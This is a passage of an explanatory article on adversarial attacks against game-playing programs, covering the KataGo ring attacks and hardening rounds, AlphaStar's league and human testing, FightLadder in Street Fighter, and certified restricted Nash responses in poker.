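- The continuous attacker, so called because they kept updating its opponent to the latest KataGo, captures rings. It won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.
- The gift attacker found a weakness that doesn't involve a ring. KataGo needlessly lets it capture two stones, and a rule against repeating an earlier position then stops KataGo from recapturing. This brings a group of the attacker's stones back to life. The gift attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits, although the December network probably plays better than any human with only 64.

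Wu looked at older networks after hearing about the gift attack and found that they misjudged the same positions. Years of self-play and public use had not revealed the weakness.

In February 2024 he added positions from both attackers to the training data. By May the continuous attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker's at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to no wins in 200 games. Tseng and colleagues responded with the big attacker, which builds a larger, oblong ring. It won 75% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

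Training compute should rise with each new attack if hardening were making KataGo steadily safer, but there is no sign of that here. The big attacker needed 293 GPU-days of additional training and the continuous attacker needed 1,098, though both started from the attacker that had beaten the May 2023 network. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the continuous attacker's long training schedule and some bad luck explain the difference.

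### Nine rounds of attack and defence

A few hand-made positions are a fairly light form of training, so Tseng and colleagues also tried a heavier one. They started with the undefended KataGo of 2022 and the original attacker, then repeated two steps nine times:

1. Train the defender until it stops improving against the latest attacker. It plays 18% of its games against that attacker and the rest against itself.
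2. Train the attacker further against a fixed copy of the new defender.

This resembles the double oracle loop, except that neither side trains against an equilibrium mixture. The defender's training data still included its games against all the earlier attackers.

With a moderate amount of search, the final defender lost only a few percent of games to the original attacker and the eight that came after it. Judged by these opponents, which were the ones used in its training, it was close to safe. The ninth attacker after the original, which no defender had trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. It used the same general method as before, with a small diamond-shaped group inside the ring.

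Tseng and colleagues also trained two attackers that had never played the intermediate defenders. The atari attacker, named after the Go term for a stone that the opponent can capture on the next move, won 81% of games at 512 visits. The stall attacker, which begins by passing several times, won 91%. Both found new versions of the ring attack, but at 4,096 visits they won only 4% and 5% of games.

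The table gives the attackers' win rates in percent, by the number of visits the defender used. The attackers always used 600.

| Defender | Attacker | Attacker's starting point | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original | Random play | – | 97 | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | Early version of the original | 91 | – | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Continuous | May 2023 attacker | – | 65 | 27 |
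| KataGo, May 2024 | Big | May 2023 attacker | – | 75 | 56 |
| After nine rounds | Ninth | Eighth attacker | – | 59 | 42 |
| After nine rounds | Atari | Early version of the original | 81 | 4 | – |
| After nine rounds | Stall | Original | 91 | 5 | – |

Even with no search, the gift, atari and stall attackers won between 13% and 29% of games against defenders with 512 visits. The attackers normally search slightly more than the defenders at 512 visits, but this doesn't explain their wins.

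The ninth attacker's 42% win rate doesn't prove that the defender's exploitability is above zero, since a copy of the defender would win 50%. At 4,096 visits, even the undefended KataGo of 2022 won 66% of games against the final defender, because hardening had somewhat weakened the defender's ordinary play. The ninth attacker's result matters because it shows that after nine rounds of training, the defender still made a blunder that an amateur would avoid, even at a very high level of search.

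The compute comparison also depends on what is counted. Tseng and colleagues report that the atari attacker used under 5% of the defender's training compute, and the ninth attacker 26%. But most of the defender's 28,296 GPU-days went into the 2022 KataGo, before any hardening. The nine rounds of defence took 282 GPU-days, and the eight attackers they required took another 4,109. The atari attacker's 1,401 GPU-days are about a third of that combined 4,391, so attacking still took less compute than defending, but by a much smaller factor than the 5% figure suggests.

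### How much protection carried over

Training against known attackers gave some protection against unknown ones. The continuous attacker, which had trained against KataGo's December 2023 network, won only 5% of its games against the final defender of the nine rounds, which had not trained against it. The defender's resistance to this attacker improved over the first four rounds and then levelled off. Against the December network, the atari attacker won 4% of its games at 256 visits, but the ninth attacker, which had never trained against that network, won 36% at 4,096 visits.

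The defences therefore worked much better against attackers trained on another program than against attackers trained on the defender itself. An opponent who learned to play elsewhere will probably miss the particular ring shapes that still work, unless they have time to find them by practising against a copy of the program.

More search also seems to protect a hardened program better than it protected the original KataGo. The original attacker improved quickly at high visits once it had found the ring attack, but the atari and stall attackers stopped improving before they could win regularly at 4,096 visits. The ninth attacker shows that attacks can work at 65,536 visits, so the other two may have settled on poor versions of their attacks. They may also have needed more time, since the original attacker made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly improved.

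### How independent the attackers are

The nine attackers from the alternating rounds, the stall attacker and all the attackers of KataGo's hardened networks except the gift attacker descend from the finished original attacker, which could already capture rings. They are therefore not separate successes, and it isn't surprising that they found more rings.

The atari and gift attackers are more independent. They started from an early version of the original attacker, which did not yet use rings and could beat KataGo only when KataGo played without real search. One then discovered a ring attack and the other a new kind of attack. This is better evidence that attackers naturally find the ring weakness, though it comes from two runs with the same starting point. Tseng and colleagues note that the atari attacker's play still resembles that early version. They also trained an attacker from a copy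 of KataGo itself, but it made no progress in 50 million training steps.

The similarity between these attacks doesn't weaken the lower bounds they provide, but it limits what they show about the remaining weaknesses. If most of the attackers started out looking for rings, their success in finding them is little evidence about what else might be wrong with KataGo. The attacks also don't show how much compute an attacker starting from scratch would need to beat a hardened program.

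Pelrine's games offer a partial check, since a person can't start from an attacker's network. He studied the game records and then played without computer help. He needed over 20 attempts to copy the continuous attack against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. With the big attack, he beat the same network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. He could reproduce the gift attack only when KataGo used a single visit. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, has published that game. His success shows that the weaknesses don't depend on fine details of the attackers' play, but he too learned the weaknesses from the attackers.

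### A vision transformer

Wu had suggested that the vulnerability might come from KataGo's use of a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points, layer by layer. Such a network might learn a local rule for deciding whether a group is safe, and the rule might fail when a group closes into a large ring. A vision transformer can compare distant parts of the board directly, so it might avoid this mistake.

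Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer from scratch by self-play. With 65,536 visits, it played at about the level of the best professionals. It won two of three games against professionals, one of them after the opponent agreed to avoid an opening that the transformer handled badly. The original attacker, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After 409 GPU-days of further training, an attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand at that search level.

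In one 11-by-11 position, for example, Black was winning because White's ring was about to be captured, but the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning with 512 visits. When the researchers changed a single stone so that the ring no longer closed, it correctly gave White 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, it also evaluated the original position correctly.

So convolution isn't necessary for the weakness. The test doesn't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. Tseng and colleagues also cite work on ResTNet, which combines convolutional and transformer layers. It was more robust than a convolutional network of similar size on a set of ring positions, but still vulnerable.

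### Explanations and how to test them

Tseng and colleagues give two main reasons why the defences failed. First, the defences generalize poorly. A program that has learned to handle one kind of ring doesn't reliably handle the next, even though a person would see them as the same problem. Second, the training has too little variety. In self-play, the opponent shares the program's blind spots, so neither side learns to punish a mistake about rings. Their transformer became more vulnerable to the original attacker as it trained, even as it got stronger at ordinary Go.

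The nine rounds were less varied than one might expect. Training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders, so from the fifth round to the eighth the researchers trained attackers only against defenders with at most 64 visits. Several of these attackers were weak, and the defender may have learned little from them. Tseng and colleagues consider it possible that a much larger and more varied set of attackers would work, because defending against any fixed attack takes little computation. They suggest looking for faster ways to produce attackers, or using PSRO or similar methods in place of self-play.

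Neither suggestion has direct support in Go yet. One test would be to train one program by self-play and another with PSRO, bring them to the same strength, and attack both with the same budget from several random starting points. If the PSRO program took much longer to beat, that would support the idea that self-play is the problem. If both were beaten equally fast, the cause would more likely be something they share. *Beyond the Board*, a 2024 summary by the researchers' institute, FAR.AI, mentions the strategic structure of Go as one candidate.

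To test whether the defences generalize poorly or just need more data, one could harden a series of programs against 5, 10, 20 and 40 attackers and measure how much training a new attacker needs to beat each one. If that amount rose steeply with the number of attackers, it would suggest that the defences need more data. So far there are only a few data points, and they come from attackers that differ in too many other ways.

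A commenter on *Beyond the Board* proposed that some of the attacks work by delaying the disaster beyond what the network and its search can foresee. Some evidence supports this. In games that KataGo lost with 1,600 visits, its last chance to save itself came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture, compared with 8.4 moves when it had 10 million visits. The attacker apparently sets deeper traps for opponents that search more. But the 11-by-11 position is hard to explain by depth alone, because changing one stone removed the error. Wu pointed out in reply to the comment that the atari attack and the attack on the transformer both still target rings. Testing more pairs of positions like the 11-by-11 pair, equally deep but with and without a closed ring, would separate the two explanations better than playing more matches.

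### Newer networks

After these experiments, in May 2024, the KataGo project began releasing a larger and stronger type of network. Tseng and colleagues did not attack it because their software would have needed considerable work to run it. The latest revision of their paper, from January 2025, still reports the 56% against the older type as the best result at high search against KataGo's own hardened networks. No later study seems to have attacked the larger networks with a newly trained attacker, so it is unknown whether they have the same weakness.

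A later KataGo feature could help with blind spots in general. According to the October 2025 release notes, the program can now reuse a surprising move that it finds deep in a variation when the user steps back to an earlier position. This helps people study games with KataGo, but it doesn't retrain the network, and it only works once the search has found the move, which tends to happen too late in a ring attack.

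## What the guarantees cover when the opponent is human

Most people who play against a program aren't looking for its weaknesses, and few could spend a thousand GPU-days on the search if they were. A program can therefore be very exploitable and still beat nearly everyone it meets. When researchers say that a program is safe against human players, they could mean any of three things:

- Worst-case safety: no strategy that the rules allow can win more than a stated amount against the program, on average.
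- Safety against mixtures of the population: nobody who plays like some mixture of its training opponents can win more than a stated amount.
- A good average against sampled players: the program did well against a group of people who actually played it.

Worst-case safety covers every human opponent, however well they know the program and however often they have played it, because exploitability is defined by a maximum over all opposing strategies, including any a person could play. But establishing worst-case safety requires an exact best response or a proof, so it can be done only for small games and a few larger ones, such as limit hold'em.

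A safety guarantee against mixtures of the population's policies covers human opponents only if they play like the population, or close enough to it for the distance bound to be useful. The play of someone who switches plans mid-game usually falls outside the policy hull.

A program's good average result against human opponents doesn't depend on any theory about the game, and it is the kind of evidence researchers usually have when they call a program superhuman.

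### What a run of wins shows

Suppose a program plays $n$ independent games against players drawn at random from some group, and loses none. If its true loss rate is $q$, the chance of this is $(1-q)^n$, which is less than 5% once $q$ exceeds about $3/n$, because $\ln 0.05 \approx -3$. So with 95% confidence, the loss rate is at most about $3/n$. For 3,000 games, this limit is about 0.1%.

The games have to be independent, and games against the same person usually aren't. If 30 people play 100 games each, there are 3,000 games but only 30 chances to meet someone who knows a winning trick. The same calculation can then rule out only that more than about 10% of people know one.

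The limit also applies only while the mix of opponents stays the same. A loss rate of 0.05% could mean that every player has a 0.05% chance of winning, or that one player in 2,000 knows an exploit that always works and nobody else ever wins. The results of 3,000 games against different people would look the same in both cases, with a 22% chance that the program goes unbeaten.

If the player who knows the exploit posts a video of it and a fifth of the other players copy it, the program starts losing 20% of its games, which is 200 times the limit from the test. The program hasn't changed, and the test was right about the players it sampled. A longer test wouldn't have helped much. After 300,000 games without a loss, the limit would be 0.001%, but a copied exploit could still raise the loss rate to 20%. Worst-case safety doesn't have this problem, because the maximum already includes the exploit,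 whether or not anyone has found it.

Exploits of this kind do spread, as KataGo's did when people learned the ring attack from published game records.

### AlphaStar's league

One response is to look for exploits during training. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program from 2019, used a population in which most of the learning agents had the job of finding weaknesses in the others. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, call this population the league. It had twelve learning agents at any time and stored frozen copies of them as they improved, almost 900 in all over 44 days. The agents differed mainly in whom they played:

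- Three main agents, one for each of the game's three races, were the programs that DeepMind meant to use. They played 35% of their games against the current main agents and 50% against all the stored players. The other 15% were against old main agents that they could no longer beat and past main exploiters, or more self-play if there were none.
- Three main exploiters trained to beat the current main agents. One that was winning less than 20% of the time could practise on earlier versions of them first. The league stored a copy once the exploiter beat all three main agents in over 70% of games, or when its time ran out. It then started again from a network that imitated human players.
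- Six league exploiters trained against all the stored players, looking for strategies that nobody in the league could beat. The league stored a copy when one beat every stored player in over 70% of games or ran out of time, and a quarter of the time that exploiter also started again.

The stored opponents were not chosen evenly. If agent $A$ currently beats opponent $B$ with probability $x$, the league picks $B$ with probability proportional to

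$$f(x) = (1-x)^k,$$

where a larger $k$ concentrates more of the games on difficult opponents. An opponent that $A$ always beats gets no games. Suppose that there are 900 stored players, one of which has an exploit that always beats $A$, while $A$ beats each of the others 95% of the time. An even choice would give the exploit 0.1% of the games, which is easy to ignore when learning to win on average. With $k=1$ it gets 2%, and with $k=2$ it gets 31%. For main exploiters and struggling main agents, the league used $f(x) = x(1-x)$ instead, which favours opponents of about equal strength, because an agent that always loses learns very little.

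Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft* describes a match in which AlphaStar used a single unit to plug a planned gap in a defensive wall of buildings. Oriol Vinyals, a researcher on the project, attributed this habit to reinforcement learning in general but especially to the exploiters, which would have punished an imperfect wall.

Human games also shaped the league. Every agent began by imitating 971,000 recorded games from roughly the top 22% of players, and training then penalized choices that departed from that imitation. Main agents were also rewarded for following openings taken from human games. This probably brought the population closer to the way people play, and safety against mixtures covers human players only if the population is close to them. But Vinyals and colleagues didn't measure how close it came.

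### What the ablations measured

To see which parts of the method mattered, Vinyals and colleagues trained smaller versions with some parts removed. They used one map and one race, and rated these versions against a fixed set of test agents, which included early members of the full league.

With only main agents, the Elo rating was 1540. Adding main exploiters raised it to 1693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1824. Human data mattered far more. Without it, the rating was 149, lower than the 418 scored by the game's built-in "very easy" opponent.

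An agent can also have a high rating when it can no longer reliably beat some of its own past versions. Pure self-play reached a rating of 1519, almost the same as the 1540 for a half-and-half mix of self-play and games against difficult past opponents. But each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training, was 46% for self-play and around 70% for the methods that kept practising against old versions.

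The researchers also compared whole leagues by relative population performance, which tests the best mixture of strategies from one league against the best mixture from the other. Balduzzi and colleagues used the same test for populations. The researchers describe it as a measure of exploitability, but it excludes any strategy that neither league contains.

The closest thing to an outside test used 17 agents that followed particular human strategies, such as an early cannon rush, and were never part of the league. The main agents did better against them as training went on, which is evidence that what they learned in the league carried over to some unfamiliar opponents. But the 17 agents weren't trained to beat the finished AlphaStar, so they resemble ordinary players more than attackers.

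The main exploiters also did worse over time. Vinyals and colleagues take this as another sign that the main agents were getting harder to exploit, and they may well be right. But each exploiter had limited time and restarted from an imitation of human play, so its failure doesn't rule out weaknesses that take longer to find.

The league's payoff matrix contained around 3,000,000 three-player cycles with at least one exploiter, in which each player beat the next at least 70% of the time. Only around 200 such cycles consisted entirely of main agents. The difference is too large to be explained by exploiters being more numerous. If a quarter of the stored players were main agents, about one in 64 groups of three would contain only main agents, compared with one in 15,000 of the cycles. So the main agents, which had learned to beat everyone, could mostly be ranked, but the ranking failed when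 it included exploiters, which were built to beat particular opponents. A human player who has studied one program is more like an exploiter than a main agent.

### AlphaStar and OpenAI Five against people

AlphaStar then played people on Battle.net, StarCraft II's official online service. DeepMind (2019) announced that it reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of active players. The final version played 30 games with each race.

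AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts, so its opponents didn't know what they were facing and couldn't prepare for it. When someone identified an earlier version after 50 games, the researchers stopped that test. They spread the final version's games over several accounts, partly so that it wouldn't be recognised. Their rating calculation also assumed that the results were independent. These conditions are sensible for measuring average performance against ordinary players, but Vinyals and colleagues say explicitly that the evaluation doesn't directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar is under repeated play.

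Ninety games are also too few to detect a rare exploit. If 1% of players had a strategy that always beat AlphaStar, there would be a 40% chance that none of 90 random opponents used it. If one opponent did use it, the game would appear as one of several losses, with no sign that the same strategy would win again.

An earlier version won all ten games against two professionals in December 2018. Even if those games had been independent, ten wins would only limit the loss rate to about 26%. That version could also see more of the map at once than a person can. A prototype with a camera view like a human player's played one follow-up game against one of the professionals and lost.

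OpenAI Five, a program from the same period, played Dota 2, a game between two teams of five. According to Vinyals and colleagues, it defeated a professional team and 99.4% of online players, under simplified rules and with a restricted choice of characters. Human players still found exploits in it. Czarnecki and colleagues cite these exploits, without describing any, as an example of how training can find a strategy that passes its own test but is still highly exploitable. Exploits are compatible with the high success rate because a trick that only a few players know hardly affects the average. The 99.4% figure would be a poor forecast of how OpenAI Five would do once everyone knew the trick.

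### Trained attackers and people in Street Fighter

*FightLadder* (2024) compares several training methods in Street Fighter II by rating and by play against trained attackers and humans. Both players control the character Ryu. The methods include a league like AlphaStar's, PSRO, and fictitious self-play, in which a program trains against all its past versions equally. Two simpler methods train the two players against each other's latest versions, one with equal learning rates and the other with very different ones. All the population methods started from a baseline program that had trained only against the game's hardest built-in opponent.

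The researchers then froze the highest-rated program from each method and trained an attacker against it until the attacker stopped improving. The table gives results for programs playing on the left and right of the screen. Attackers' win rates are averages over three runs, in percent.

| Method | Best Elo, left / right | Attacker's wins, left / right |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 99 ± 2 / 99 ± 1 |
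| Latest versions, equal rates | 1082 / 1164 | 96 ± 3 / 91 ± 3 |
| Latest versions, different rates | 1080 / 919 | 96 ± 2 / 90 ± 5 |
| Fictitious self-play | 1079 / 1150 | 100 ± 0 / 95 ± 1 |
| PSRO | 1262 / 1517 | 97 ± 2 / 88 ± 5 |
| League | 1682 / 1503 | 94 ± 5 / 94 ± 0 |
| Built-in opponent | 1395 / 1541 | – |

Nine of the ten programs that trained against other programs were harder to exploit than the baseline, but the improvement was small. The attackers still won at least 88% of games against each of them. An equilibrium strategy limits any attacker to about 50% if the two sides are equally strong.

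League training had a much larger effect on ratings than on exploitability. On the left side, its best program was rated 600 points above the best from equal-rate training, enough to predict a 97% score against it. The attacker's win rate against the league program was only 2 percentage points lower, and on the right side it was 3 percentage points higher. The league had also used about 14 times as many training steps. Part of the reason the win rates differed so little is that they were all close to 100%. The time each attacker needed might have distinguished the methods better.

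This weakness was not visible in results inside the league. At one point in training, the league's left-hand main agent won most of its games against every right-hand member except the current main agent. But an attacker from outside the league could learn to win 94% of its games against the program the league eventually produced.

People could beat the programs too. The programs did some things well, such as defending against attacks, but a person who stayed on the defensive and used well-timed low kicks could beat them "rather consistently". The researchers don't say how many people took part or how many games they won, and their illustration shows one player, so there is too little information to estimate how often an average player would win. It is still reasonable evidence that a simple exploit exists, because one person who can repeat the exploit is enough to show that.

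The programs weren't especially strong. On the right side, the built-in opponent was rated above all of them, and on the left, only the league's best program was rated above the built-in opponent. The study shows that playing against a varied population didn't remove a weakness simple enough for people to find by hand, but it doesn't show that a superhuman fighting-game program would have the same weakness. Ding's 2026 doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning*, reprints the study with the same table, so the results there date from 2024 and don't test newer methods.

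### Restricted Nash responses

Against a weak player, a best response to a model of that player can win much more than an equilibrium strategy if the model is right, but lose badly if it is wrong. The restricted Nash response, which Johanson and others introduced in 2007, is a compromise between the best response and the equilibrium strategy.

It changes the game so that the opponent must follow the model $m$ with probability $p$ and may otherwise play anything. The program then plays its side of the equilibrium of this changed game, which means that it solves

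$$\max_{\sigma}\Big[p\,u(\sigma, m) + (1-p)\min_{\pi} u(\sigma,\pi)\Big].$$

With $p=0$ this is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and with $p=1$ it is a best response to the model. Suppose that in the five-strategy game the model predicts that the opponent always plays rock. As $p$ rises, the solution changes twice:

| $p$ | Restricted Nash response | Payoff against rock | Worst possible payoff |
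|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | Strong | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1/2 to 3/4 | Half paper, half Strong | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Above 3/4 | Paper | 1 | −1 |

Gaining the first extra 0.25 against rock lowers the worst-case payoff by 0.25, and gaining the next 0.25 lowers it by a further 0.75. In this game, the middle option is worth considering if a player is fairly confident about the opponent, but playing only paper requires much more confidence.

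This is useful against people because the model can come from records of human games, and the program doesn't have to assume that the next person will play like the previous ones. The value of $p$ sets how much the program relies on the model. But $p$ doesn't by itself limit the loss, so someone still has to measure the resulting strategy's worst-case loss.

### Certifying the worst case

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, make this measurement part of the method. Their program begins with an approximate equilibrium strategy for a small poker game and learns about its opponent during the match. At set points, it does the following:

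1. It groups similar situations and counts how often the opponent takes each action. It acts on a difference from equilibrium play only if a confidence interval lies more than 10 percentage points away. The intervals allow for repeated checking, so under the method's assumptions the chance of any false alarm in the whole match is at most 5%.
2. It builds a cautious model of the opponent, which contains only the smallest difference consistent with each interval.
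3. It computes restricted responses for several values of $p$. In this version, the opponent mixes the model and free play at every decision, rather than choosing between them once per game.
4. It computes an exact best response to each candidate and rejects any candidate that could lose more than a fixed budget.

The best responder's winnings above the value of the game are the candidate's certificate, $B$. If the program plays only strategies with $B \le 0.15$, then for every opponent $\pi$

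$$u(\sigma, \pi) \ge v - 0.15.$$

The guarantee limits the program's exploitability to a chosen amount, even if the opponent knows the strategy and changes their play from hand to hand. A bad model of the opponent can reduce the program's winnings but can't affect the guarantee, because the best-response calculation doesn't use the model.

Li and Huang tested the method in Leduc poker against 24 scripted opponents, in matches of 800 hands. Half of the opponents made one or two obvious mistakes, and the others deviated slightly from equilibrium everywhere. The table shows winnings in chips per hand over the last fifth of the match, relative to equilibrium play. The last column shows the exploitability of the most exploitable strategy each method played.

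| Method | Winnings | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0 | about 0 |
| Exact best response to the true opponent | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Best response to the model in half the hands, equilibrium in the rest | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response, $p$ fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Certified restricted response | 0.209 | 0.150 |

Switching between an equilibrium and a best response won slightly more than the certified method but was over 13 times as exploitable. A best response to a model can be extremely easy to beat even when the model is close to equilibrium, and playing it half the time only halves that exploitability. The restricted response allows for other opponents at each decision, so it is much less exploitable.

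Fixing $p$ at 0.5 did almost as well and happened to stay within the budget. In a smaller test, fixing it at 0.7 gave an exploitability of 0.248. The certificate therefore adds little to the winnings and is mainly useful for checking before play whether a strategy is within the budget.

Li and Huang also tested the method against opponents designed to exploit it. One played badly until the program adapted, then switched to a best response. The certified program lost an average of 0.009 chips a hand to it, while the same program without a budget lost 1.25. Across 36,000 hands in three small games, no expected loss exceeded its certificate by more than the 0.005 allowed for numerical error. The guarantee follows from the definition of a best response, so this result is mainly a check that the software works.

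A budget of 0.15 chips a hand allows an expected loss of 120 chips over 800 hands, which isn't negligible. The losses in these tests were far smaller.

None of the opponents were people. Li and Huang note that small deviations spread over many decisions are natural in human play, and these were the hardest to detect. In separate runs against the 12 opponents that deviated this way, the method found something to exploit in only 1 after 800 hands, 5 after 2,400 and 7 after 5,000. Against a person who plays a few hundred hands, it would probably stay at or near equilibrium most of the time. A model prepared in advance from other people's games could shorten the wait, and the certificate would hold even if this person played differently.

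Game size is a more serious obstacle. The largest of the three games has 780 information sets, and computing a certificate takes between 3 and 22 milliseconds. A certificate requires an exact best response, which nobody can compute in no-limit hold'em or StarCraft II. A trained attacker can't replace the exact best response, because the attacker's result is only a lower bound on the possible loss. Li and Huang name a reliable approximation for larger games as the main next step.
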